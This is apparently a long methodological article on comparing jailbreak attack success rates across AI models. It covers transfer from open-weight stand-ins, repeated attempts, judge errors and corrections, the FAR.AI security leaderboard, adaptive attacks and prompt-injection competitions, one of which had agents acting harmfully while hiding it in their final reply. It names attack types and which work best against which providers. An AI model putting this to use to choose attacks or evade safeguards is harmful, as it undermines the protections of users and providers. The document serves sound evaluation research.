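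Their results show how unreliable the inference can be. Besides testing transfer, they ran the same attack methods from scratch on ten models, five open-weight and five proprietary. The next table compares the results of three of the most effective attacks on the open-weight models with the same attacks' results on four of the proprietary models. The fifth proprietary model, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, was about as vulnerable as the open-weight models.

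| Attack | Five open-weight models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation using token probabilities | 91% to 99% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful request disguised as another task | 66% to 91% | 79.5% | 68.5% | 27% | 0% |
| Conversation over several turns | 64.5% to 79.5% | 35.5% | 53% | 25% | 73% |

The optimisation attack ranked first on the open-weight models, where it worked almost every time, but it almost never worked on the four proprietary models. The disguised-task attack ranked second on the open-weight models and remained highly effective on two of the proprietary ones. Some of this difference may come from APIs that withhold token probabilities. A team that tested only the open-weight models would have expected the optimisation attack to work just as well on the proprietary ones.

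An open-weight model can be a poor stand-in even for a proprietary model from the same developer. Alibaba develops both the proprietary Qwen2.5-Max and the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. The first two attacks succeeded on 96% and 82% of requests to the open-weight model, but on none to Qwen2.5-Max. The third attack was about equally effective on both, at 79.5% and 73%. A filter or additional training by Alibaba aimed at known attacks could explain this pattern, but success rates can't confirm it.

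A related model can still be a better choice than an unrelated one. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) paired each proprietary target with an open-weight counterpart, in two cases from the same developer as the target, and found that these counterparts were better stand-ins than open-weight models paired at random. This result helps a team choose among open-weight models, but it doesn't show that even the best one is a good substitute.

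The open-weight models tested also differ from proprietary ones in scale. Meade and colleagues used models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues' largest had 13 billion. Some of a small model's resistance to attack may come from limited ability. The agent study's researchers suspect this of Gemma3-4B, which was harder to attack than Qwen3-4B but also worse at its ordinary tasks. A larger model from the same family might therefore be easier to attack.

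A difference in size isn't always a serious obstacle. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested, on 15 target models, an algorithm that learns which of several jailbreaks to choose. Results from smaller models transferred quite effectively to larger ones in the same family. Teams with enough hardware can also narrow the size gap by using very large open-weight models, such as the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. But an open-weight model of any size lacks the proprietary provider's own filters, so even an excellent stand-in for the proprietary model only partly represents the deployed system.

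Open-weight results are most useful when the conclusion doesn't depend on a particular proprietary model. Meade and colleagues, for instance, could refute universal transfer using open-weight models alone. The results also matter because people use open-weight models directly. If attackers can develop prompts on a well-defended model and reuse them on weaker ones, users of the weaker models are at risk regardless of what the large providers do.

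Open-weight models are also good for studying how attacks work, although the findings may still vary between models. Ball and colleagues also measured how far a suffix moves a request at right angles to the refusal direction. In their joint analysis, a larger sideways shift made success more likely on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but less likely on Llama 2 and Vicuna, so a study of only one of these models would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it used. The effect of push was positive on all four, which makes it a better candidate for a general mechanism, but researchers outside the providers can't measure it inside Claude or GPT.

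They can't measure Angell and colleagues' similarity either, because it requires the internal representations of both models. AUROC needs only each prompt's strength on the open-weight model and the proprietary model's responses. A team with permission could therefore test a stand-in before relying on it by sending a random sample of its prompts to both models. With 200 prompts and ten responses to each, the proprietary model would cost about $52 at the earlier example's 2.6 cents per response.

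If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the open-weight model doesn't help predict which prompts will work. If it is high, the team can use the open-weight model to screen a much larger set of prompts and spend its API budget on the most informative ones. The team still has to estimate the success rate from the random sample on the proprietary model, because prompts selected for their strength would inflate the estimate.

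## Making success rates comparable across models

A team that measures a success rate of 20% on one provider's model and 10% on another's can't conclude from those rates alone that the second model is harder to jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for that conclusion. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). They illustrate conceptual coherence with a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show which drug is better.

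### Several success rates from the same responses

Suppose a team tries four role-play templates once each on 100 harmful requests, making 400 attempts on one model. The templates succeed on 20, 15, 10 and 5 requests, and no request yields to more than one template. The team could report any of these figures as its ASR:

| What the rate describes | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 50 of 400 | 12.5% |
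| Requests on which the best single template succeeded | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Requests on which at least one template succeeded | 50 of 100 | 50% |

If another team reports a 20% success rate for a different provider's model without defining the rate, readers can't tell which model is more robust. More specific terms can also be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study used "top-1" to mean the share of requests on which at least one attack worked, while another used it to mean the success rate of the best single template.

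The best template's 20% is probably also too high an estimate for new requests, because the team chose that template after seeing the results. Testing it on requests that weren't used to choose it would give a fair estimate.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

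$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. The model is equally robust in all three cases, and the rate rises only because the attacker makes more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study of Llama 2 13B by Huang and colleagues compared one attack's best-of-392 success rate with another's one-attempt rate. The first attack collected eight responses to each request under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 responses, and a judge decided whether it was a success. This attack had a success rate of 89%. The second attack optimised a suffix over 500 steps, then generated a single response, and had a success rate of 31%.

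Huang and colleagues concluded that the sampling attack was more effective, which may be true but can't be established from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the suffix attack 392 chances, using suffixes from its intermediate steps.

The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80, while model B has a 5% chance of answering each of the 100 on each attempt. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is 20% for A and 5% for B. With 50 attempts, it is still 20% for A but about 92% for B, so A is safer against someone who keeps trying.

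Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect within one model. On Llama 2 13B, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it from almost zero to a small chance for others. Over 49 attempts, those small chances often produced a success. Comparisons of best-of-many rates therefore depend heavily on temperature, which some providers don't let users control.

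With enough attempts, even plain requests can seem to work as well as a strong jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 unaltered requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues had written those requests to evaluate 17 jailbreaks. They reported a success rate of 88% for their best jailbreak on the same model with about 50 attempts, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. A study that gives a jailbreak 50 attempts needs a baseline that gives the plain request 50 as well.

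An attack's success rate depends on how its attempts are arranged as well as how many it gets. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small open-weight models. On one of them, Vicuna 7B, they first gave a rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and gave an attack that uses nested fictional scenes a single response. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and the fictional attack 32%. When they limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and allowed the fictional attack five responses, rewriting's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional attack's rose to 66%.

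Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of searches and the number of responses together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They also used only 50 requests, didn't repeat the complete experiment and made no claim of statistical significance. Gaps this wide are unlikely to come only from the choice of 50 requests, but a second run might still give noticeably different rates.

A team comparing providers should therefore give every model the same number and arrangement of attempts. A graph of ASR against the number of attempts is more informative than a single rate because it would show where the ranking of models A and B reverses.

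### How a judge's mistakes distort a comparison

Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, the judge's errors can make one model look more vulnerable than the other. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it marks as successes.

If the true success rate is $\alpha$, then a share $\alpha$ of the responses are real successes, and the judge marks a fraction TPR of them. The remaining $1-\alpha$ are failures, and the judge wrongly marks a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that the team should expect to report:

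$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. For 100 responses from each system, the numbers work out as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
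| Real successes marked as successes | 38 | 45 |
| Failures marked as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 percentage points easier to jailbreak than System A, although the two are equally robust. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but it mostly misses successful attacks on A and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on B. Using the same judge for every model therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if its overall accuracy is the same on each.

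Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, reversing their order.

Language models can also favour their own output when they act as judges, so a judge from one of the tested providers might score that provider's responses differently from the rest. Franco's panel had no judge from Anthropic, the provider under test, but when a study tests many providers, it may be hard to find capable judges from outside all of them.

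Repeated attempts make false positives much more damaging. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successful, and its mistakes are independent, 50 attempts per request will produce an ASR of 39.5% even when every attempt fails.

Their own experiment suggests how large the problem can be. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. With a single attempt, all three judging methods gave an ASR of 0%. With 100 attempts, keyword matching gave 100%, a trained classifier 80% and a language model 50%. One researcher read the responses and, using informal criteria, put the rate at about 42%. Repetition seems to have produced some real successes, but keyword matching gave a rate more than twice the researcher's estimate.

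### How accurate the judges are

Early jailbreak studies often overstated their results because they counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% attack success rate on GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. Most of the responses they got lacked content or were incoherent. They then hired five people to rate 1,361 responses from four models, and compared the median ratings with those of automated judges.

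On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored responses 0.48 higher on average than people did. Its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo also correlated negatively with the human ranking, so choosing attacks by keyword matching could be worse than choosing at random. StrongREJECT, the researchers' own method, has a language model check for a refusal and then rate how specific and convincing the answer is. Its average error was 0.01.

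Nguyen and colleagues also tested a translation attack, which used languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% under keyword matching, the highest of eight attacks, but only 2.7%, the lowest, when a Qwen3 model judged the responses by StrongREJECT's criteria. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had simply translated the request back into English.

A judge that is stricter overall can still be more lenient on a particular attack. The trained classifier gave the fictional-scenes attack a 0% success rate, while the Qwen3 judge gave it 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, so neither figure is known to be correct. They also used Qwen3 to help build or guide two of the attacks, which could have favoured those attacks in the final scoring.

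*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. Mu used the same Qwen model for the five methods that need a general-purpose language model, so that any differences in their results would come from the methods. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of responses in one set and 95.2% in the other, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second on both sets.

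Each set came from the developers of one of the six methods, which could give that method an advantage. JADES also did best on the set that its developers didn't build, so its lead is probably real. But both sets are in English and use responses from older models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o mini, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

Mu's results also show that an inaccurate judge can produce a nearly accurate total. In the set of 330 responses, people counted 73 successes (22.1%). The published scores for JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, imply that it counted 85 (25.8%), but 30 of those were wrong and it missed 18 real successes. These errors nearly cancelled because of the set's mix of successes and failures. On a more robust model, the same judge would have fewer successes to miss and more failures to mark wrongly, so it would overstate the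 ASR by more.

Other tests found judges less reliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A trained classifier found 97.4% of the real successes, while three general-purpose language models found between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that leading judges did no better than chance on average across responses from a range of attacks and models. It also attributes some of the reported gains from repeated-sampling attacks to judge errors, which is consistent with false positives accumulating as more responses are sampled. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on a new attack or another provider's model.

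### Correcting the rate

A team that knows its judge's error rates can solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, was developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026). It gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for system B, which removes the false difference between them.

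To estimate the TPR and FPR, the team has people label a sample of responses. The sample must include responses the judge marked as failures, because any successes the judge missed are among them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting the ASR for precision, the share of marked successes that are real. For system A, that would remove the 8 false successes and give 38%, well below the true 50%.

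The correction becomes unstable when the TPR is only slightly higher than the FPR. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.20, and the true rate is 50%. The expected ASR is 25%, but if the team measures 27%, the corrected rate is 70%. With the judge from the earlier example, the same two-point error would move the corrected rate by only about three points. Halving the gap between TPR and FPR doubles the margin of error, all else being equal. If the two are equal, the formula divides by zero, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the TPR is higher.

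The corrected ASR can also be too uncertain to use when a model is robust, even with a good judge. Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.90, and people find that it wrongly marked 3 of 100 failed responses as successful. The team measures an ASR of 6%, which the formula corrects to 3.4%. But 3 mistakes in 100 are consistent with a true FPR anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5%. At the low end, the corrected ASR is 6%, and at the high end it is below zero. Without more labels, the team can't tell whether the attack worked at all. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for calculating a confidence interval and for choosing which responses to label to narrow it.

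Measuring the judge's errors on one model and reusing them for the others would reduce labelling costs, but it would make the comparison in the earlier example less accurate. Applying system A's error rates to system B gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73, which widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real data, from exam questions rather than jailbreaks. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3, so the correction made a wrong answer look more certain. The gap between the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate was 0.38 for Qwen's answers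 but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, which was too wide to show which model was more accurate.

Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++. It starts from the success rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's verdicts on that sample and on the full set. The worse the judge is, the smaller the adjustment, so with a useless judge the estimate is the human-labelled rate. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but the estimated lead of 14.9 points was too large. The method also needs a human-labelled sample from every model, so a comparison across four providers needs four samples, and probably more if the judge's errors also vary by attack.

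### Requests that one provider bans and another allows

Providers prohibit different things, so a request may test one model's safeguards and be an ordinary question for another. Suppose providers A and B both ban 80 of a study's 100 requests, and only A bans the other 20. If an attack succeeds on 10% of the requests each provider bans, A's model answers 10 requests. B's model answers 8 of the 80 banned requests, plus the 20 that B allows. The attack success rates are then 10% and 28%, even though both models enforce their providers' rules equally well.

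Both models have a 10% success rate on the 80 shared requests. Comparing only these requests is right if the team wants to know how well the models resist jailbreaks. If it wants to compare how much harmful material the products give out, it should keep all 100 requests and judge every answer by the same standard of harm, regardless of each provider's policy. B's higher rate would then reflect a real difference between the products, though the cause would be policy rather than a failed safeguard.

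Some request sets contain questions that hardly anyone would prohibit. Chu and colleagues based their 160 requests on providers' usage policies and reported that, without a jailbreak, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was 80% to 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many in the adult-content category asked about ordinary matters such as dating apps.

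They also checked all ten requests on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked only whether the model *could* do something, so a model could answer without doing anything prohibited. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence of failure "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". Much of that figure probably reflects answers that the policy allowed.

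Souly and colleagues tried to avoid this problem when they built StrongREJECT's set of 313 requests. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the hosting company DeepInfra, and kept six categories of harm that all five prohibited. They also checked that then-current models refused each request. They note that such a set can go out of date when a provider changes its policy, as OpenAI did when it lifted its ban on military uses.

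Keeping only requests that models refuse also removes the cases in which a model gives a harmful answer without any jailbreak, so the set can't be used to measure how often that happens.

Comparing harm categories needs further care, because a model with a higher ASR for fraud than for violence may simply have received milder requests about fraud. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Sending every model the same requests largely avoids the problem when comparing models, but not when judging which kind of harm a model resists least.

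### A checklist for comparing success rates

- Define the rate. State whether it counts attempts or requests, how many attempts each request gets, and whether one attack or any of several has to succeed.
- Give every model the same number and arrangement of attempts, and report the rule for stopping early. Count calls to attacker and judge models separately, since equal numbers of responses can still differ greatly in cost.
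- Send the unaltered requests to each model with the same settings, both once and as many times as the attack is allowed.
- List the providers' policies with their dates, and report results separately for the requests that all of them prohibit.
- Define success for each type of harm. A harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it, while technical instructions may need to be correct and usable.
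- State whether the average gives equal weight to every request or to every category.
- Run all judges on the same saved responses, and record each judge's version, instructions and threshold. If possible, use a different judge from the one that guided the attack.
- Ask people who don't know which model or attack produced a response to label a random sample from each model, including apparent failures.
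- Report the judge's TPR and FPR for each model, and for each attack where the sample is large enough, with confidence intervals. Give both the raw and the corrected ASR.
- Repeat at least part of the experiment from the beginning, and keep the result for each request so that models can be compared request by request.
- If the judge is barely better than chance, or its error rates differ widely between models, make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

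## Testing several providers side by side

Besides defining success clearly and checking its judge well, a team comparing providers has to choose whether to send every model the same attacks or put the same effort into breaking each one. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, sent the same attacks to models from four providers for its *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026.

### The same attacks for every model

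FAR.AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (other sources call the company xAI). It accessed them through the providers' own APIs, so it measured deployed systems.

FAR.AI's team built its attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public papers, code and forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by placing it in a role-play. The others add something to the attack, such as an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 of them at random, spread evenly over the 23 core components, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static, meaning they did not adapt to the model's responses.

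The 360 harmful requests include 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and the other half make the harmful intent plain. To get a baseline, FAR.AI sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

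FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. In describing the final test, FAR.AI instead writes "at least 75%", which matters only if a jailbreak succeeds on exactly 54 of the 72 requests. An attack that works on 60% of cyber requests is therefore not counted in the main results.

Davies uses "universal jailbreak" differently in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's testing, to mean a method that consistently gets accurate harmful information over many interactions. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the two kinds of universal jailbreak aren't interchangeable.

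### Screening in stages

Running every attack on every request would have taken 2.16 million responses, the number priced earlier at $56,160. FAR.AI saved most of that cost by testing each attack on a few requests and dropping it if it did badly:

| Step | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial screening | 8 | 4 |
| Further screening | 24 new ones | 12 |
| Full test | All 72 | 54 to count as universal |

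After the initial screening, an attack continued only against the models and in the domains where it had passed. The screening took 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 responses, one ninth of the full number. Few attacks needed the later steps on the robust models.

Screening can discard a good attack by chance, but the low pass mark, at least four successes in eight requests, makes this uncommon. If the judge makes no mistakes, an attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing, and one that works on 25% has an 11% chance. A weak attack that passes wastes some money on the next step but doesn't distort the results much.

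The full test includes the 32 requests used for screening, so an attack that passed screening partly because those requests suited it will score slightly too high. Reporting its success rate on only the other 40 requests would avoid this.

### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
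|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The difference between Grok and Gemini is too large to be due to chance in which attacks FAR.AI sampled. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the results of both searches and reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Those totals are hard to interpret because they combine a random sample with a hand-picked one.

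The counts understate the effect of expert guidance because the expert set was half the size of the random set. On Grok, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer didn't tailor the attacks to any model or domain, so a tailored set might have done even better.

Random search mostly found jailbreaks universal in just one domain, whereas many of the expert ones were universal in three or more. Some techniques raised the success rate across domains on both Grok and Gemini, while others helped only with certain models or domains. A team testing only Grok could therefore find some techniques that also work on Gemini, but it couldn't tell which ones without testing Gemini. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Claude or GPT, so it couldn't make the same comparison for them.

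The providers' older flagships gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.3 had ten in biology under the expert search and Grok 4.5 had none, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. At least for these attacks, a provider's previous flagship was a good guide to whether its next one would resist them. This may not hold for other kinds of harm, because FAR.AI chose domains where developers have put the most work into safeguards. For instance, Franco's attacks on Fable 5 succeeded on 21.7% of misinformation requests.

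Filters probably account for part of the difference between providers. When FAR.AI sent the plain requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's API rejected all of them before the model wrote anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's API rejected most of the biological and cyber requests but few of the chemical ones. All four APIs rejected more than 80% of the plain biological requests, and biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak on any model. These figures don't show how often the filters stopped requests that used a jailbreak.

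The test conditions differed slightly between models. FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the other three, and it screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level but Grok and Gemini at their highest. FAR.AI expects more reasoning to make a model harder to jailbreak. If so, the lower reasoning level put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that did best, at a disadvantage.

The dollar figures are useful for ranking the models but not as market prices, because FAR.AI calculated them for an attacker who already has its software. They also depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch post, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at $24, while the technical report's more detailed estimate is $206. For the higher estimate, FAR.AI included the cost of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable and gave less credit for near-duplicates.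 It varied the assumptions behind that estimate and got the same ranking every time.

### How far to trust the judge

GPT-5.4-mini scored every response for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and a response counted as a success only if it passed on all three. To check these verdicts, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand. GPT-5.4-mini had wrongly marked 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes.

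FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted universal jailbreaks. Under the formula from the previous section, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to have an expected score of 75%. Since hundreds of attacks scored that high, the judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is very effective. But it could easily have excluded attacks that work on 80% or 85% of requests from the count.

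The real miss rate may be higher than 23.6%. For Gemini and Grok 4.3, the sample had roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had marked as successes and as failures. A complete test with a larger share of marked failures would have more missed successes for each one the judge caught. FAR.AI also rechecked only the responses on which the judge and the human labeller had disagreed, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5%. This can reveal that the judge was right after all, but it can't find cases where both were wrong.

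The errors also varied by model and domain:

| Responses from | Failures marked as successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 24.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | Unknown |

The judge missed 33.3% of successes in biology but 11.4% in cyber, so comparing domains requires more care than comparing Gemini with Grok.

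Two of the rates are unknown because the labellers found no real jailbreaks among 100 responses from each of those models. FAR.AI writes that the judge's errors don't affect its comparison of models, but its evidence on missed successes covers only Gemini and Grok. The check also didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI tested later. Even so, judge errors are unlikely to explain the gap of 385 to zero. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had produced many harmful answers that the judge missed, the labellers would probably have found some among those 200 responses.

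### What zero successes in 1,000 means

Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random attacks doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose a share $q$ of all the possible combinations would be universal against Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is $(1-q)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

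The result is consistent with between zero and about 0.3% of the combinations being universal. Dividing 3 by the number of trials, known as the rule of three, approximates the upper limit.

The pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so a share of 0.3% would amount to over 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. The result does show that such jailbreaks are at least several times rarer on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol than on Gemini, where 1.8% of the random attacks were universal.

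FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. It is roughly what a random search would cost on average if universal jailbreaks were as common as the upper bound allows. The figure is the same for every model and domain with no universal jailbreak, even though the formula includes each model's price per attempt, so it is better read as a rough common minimum than as a separate estimate for each model. A lucky attacker could find a jailbreak early and pay much less.

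The 0.3% bound applies only to attacks drawn at random from this pool, and only to jailbreaks that the screening and the judge would have detected. If they detected only half of the real universal jailbreaks, the bound would double to about 0.6%. The 500 expert attacks don't lower the bound, because the red-teamer chose them deliberately. Their failure is good evidence about those attacks and others like them, but it can't be used to calculate a margin of error for a wider population.

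Above all, the bound doesn't cover adaptive attacks. FAR.AI left these out because they cost more, but acknowledges they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Franco's adaptive tree search, which could use a different prompt for each request, succeeded on 5.02% of requests to Fable 5.

### Differences that fixed attacks can hide

*aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety tests, shows how much an adaptive attack can change a comparison of models. It scores each model from 0 to 100, with higher scores for resisting more attacks. In its adaptive test, PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt when the target refuses.

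| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Ciphers | Adaptive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

The five models are less than five points apart with the fixed jailbreaks but 76 points apart with adaptive rewriting. A reader who saw only the fixed results might conclude that the models are about equally safe. Providers have had years to train their models on well-known jailbreaks, so a fixed set may mainly show which jailbreaks a provider has already dealt with.

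A single adaptive attack may not be a reliable test either. In the same comparison, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B scored 99 against adaptive rewriting, three points more than Claude 4.5. Qwen may be that robust, or this method may work badly on it. Running a different adaptive attack would help tell which.

Cisco found similar changes in a study of 15 proprietary models from five providers, described in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The study compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapted to the model's replies. In the conversations, attackers' success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a low single-digit rate to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. Rates against Anthropic's models also started in the low single digits but reached only 11% to 16%.

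Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models in conversation, at about 8%. So a team can't correct a fixed-attack result by assuming that adaptive attacks always succeed more often. The study had just over 1,400 conversations, or about 95 per model if Cisco divided them evenly. That is too few to distinguish small differences between models, such as Nova 2 Lite's 8% and a rate of 11%, with any confidence.

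### Two public competitions

Another way to get adaptive attacks is to offer prizes and let many people try. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large competitions of this kind with government institutes and AI developers. Participants attacked agents in simulated workplaces such as a clinic or an online shop. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the other.

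| | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| How participants attacked | Direct chat or hidden instructions | Hidden instructions only |

Most of these attacks were prompt injections, not jailbreaks, but they are useful for studying transfer because both teams later reran successful attacks on many models.

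In the earlier competition, participants got every model to break its rules in every type of scenario. The average success rate was 12.7% per user session, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. Dividing successes by attempts instead gives about 3.4%.

The later competition required participants to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and varied their order to spread participants across the models. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, but effort was still uneven, with about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini. The organisers also asked providers to switch off their filters, so these results reflect the models themselves more than FAR.AI's do.

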